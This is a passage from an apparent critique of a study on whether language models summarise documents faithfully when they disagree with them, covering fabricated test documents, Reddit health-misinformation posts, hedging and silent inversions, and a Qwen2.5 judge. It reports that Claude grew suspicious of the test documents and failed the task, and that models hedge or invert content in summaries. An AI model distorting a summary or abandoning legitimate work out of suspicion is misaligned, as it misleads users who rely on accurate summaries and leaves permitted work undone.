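The uniform documents make the comparison fair, but they are unusual in announcing sweeping conclusions from a huge study without giving any data. Claude was right when it called them fabricated. Its suspicion still led it to fail the task, though it might be less suspicious of a genuine report.

Zahraei and colleagues therefore tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Between 37% and 46% of the summaries were unfaithful. Reasoning also helped here, lowering the average rate from 40.9% to 30.5%. Most failures were hedges, and only 2 of 4,592 responses were silent inversions, so the high rate of silent inversion on the invented documents is a poor guide to how often it happens with informal posts.

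The posts have no matching versions that the models agree with, so nobody can calculate a FaithGap for them. Zahraei and colleagues treat the rates as a lower bound on unfaithfulness caused by alignment. The rates could equally be too high, since models may hedge some posts for reasons unrelated to disagreement.

The definition of hedging makes this more likely. The judge's instructions list "according to the document" and "the passage states" as distancing phrases that make a summary unfaithful, although careful writers normally attribute claims to their sources. In the paired documents, the subtraction cancels these phrases if a model uses them equally often for both versions, but on the Reddit posts each one can count as a failure.

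Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters produced all these labels. Five people checked 100 of its verdicts, and their majority agreed with it every time on whether a summary was faithful. That is good evidence that it applied its instructions as people would, but a single model wrote all 100 summaries. The five people also followed the same instructions as Qwen2.5, so their agreement can't show whether those instructions separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones correctly.
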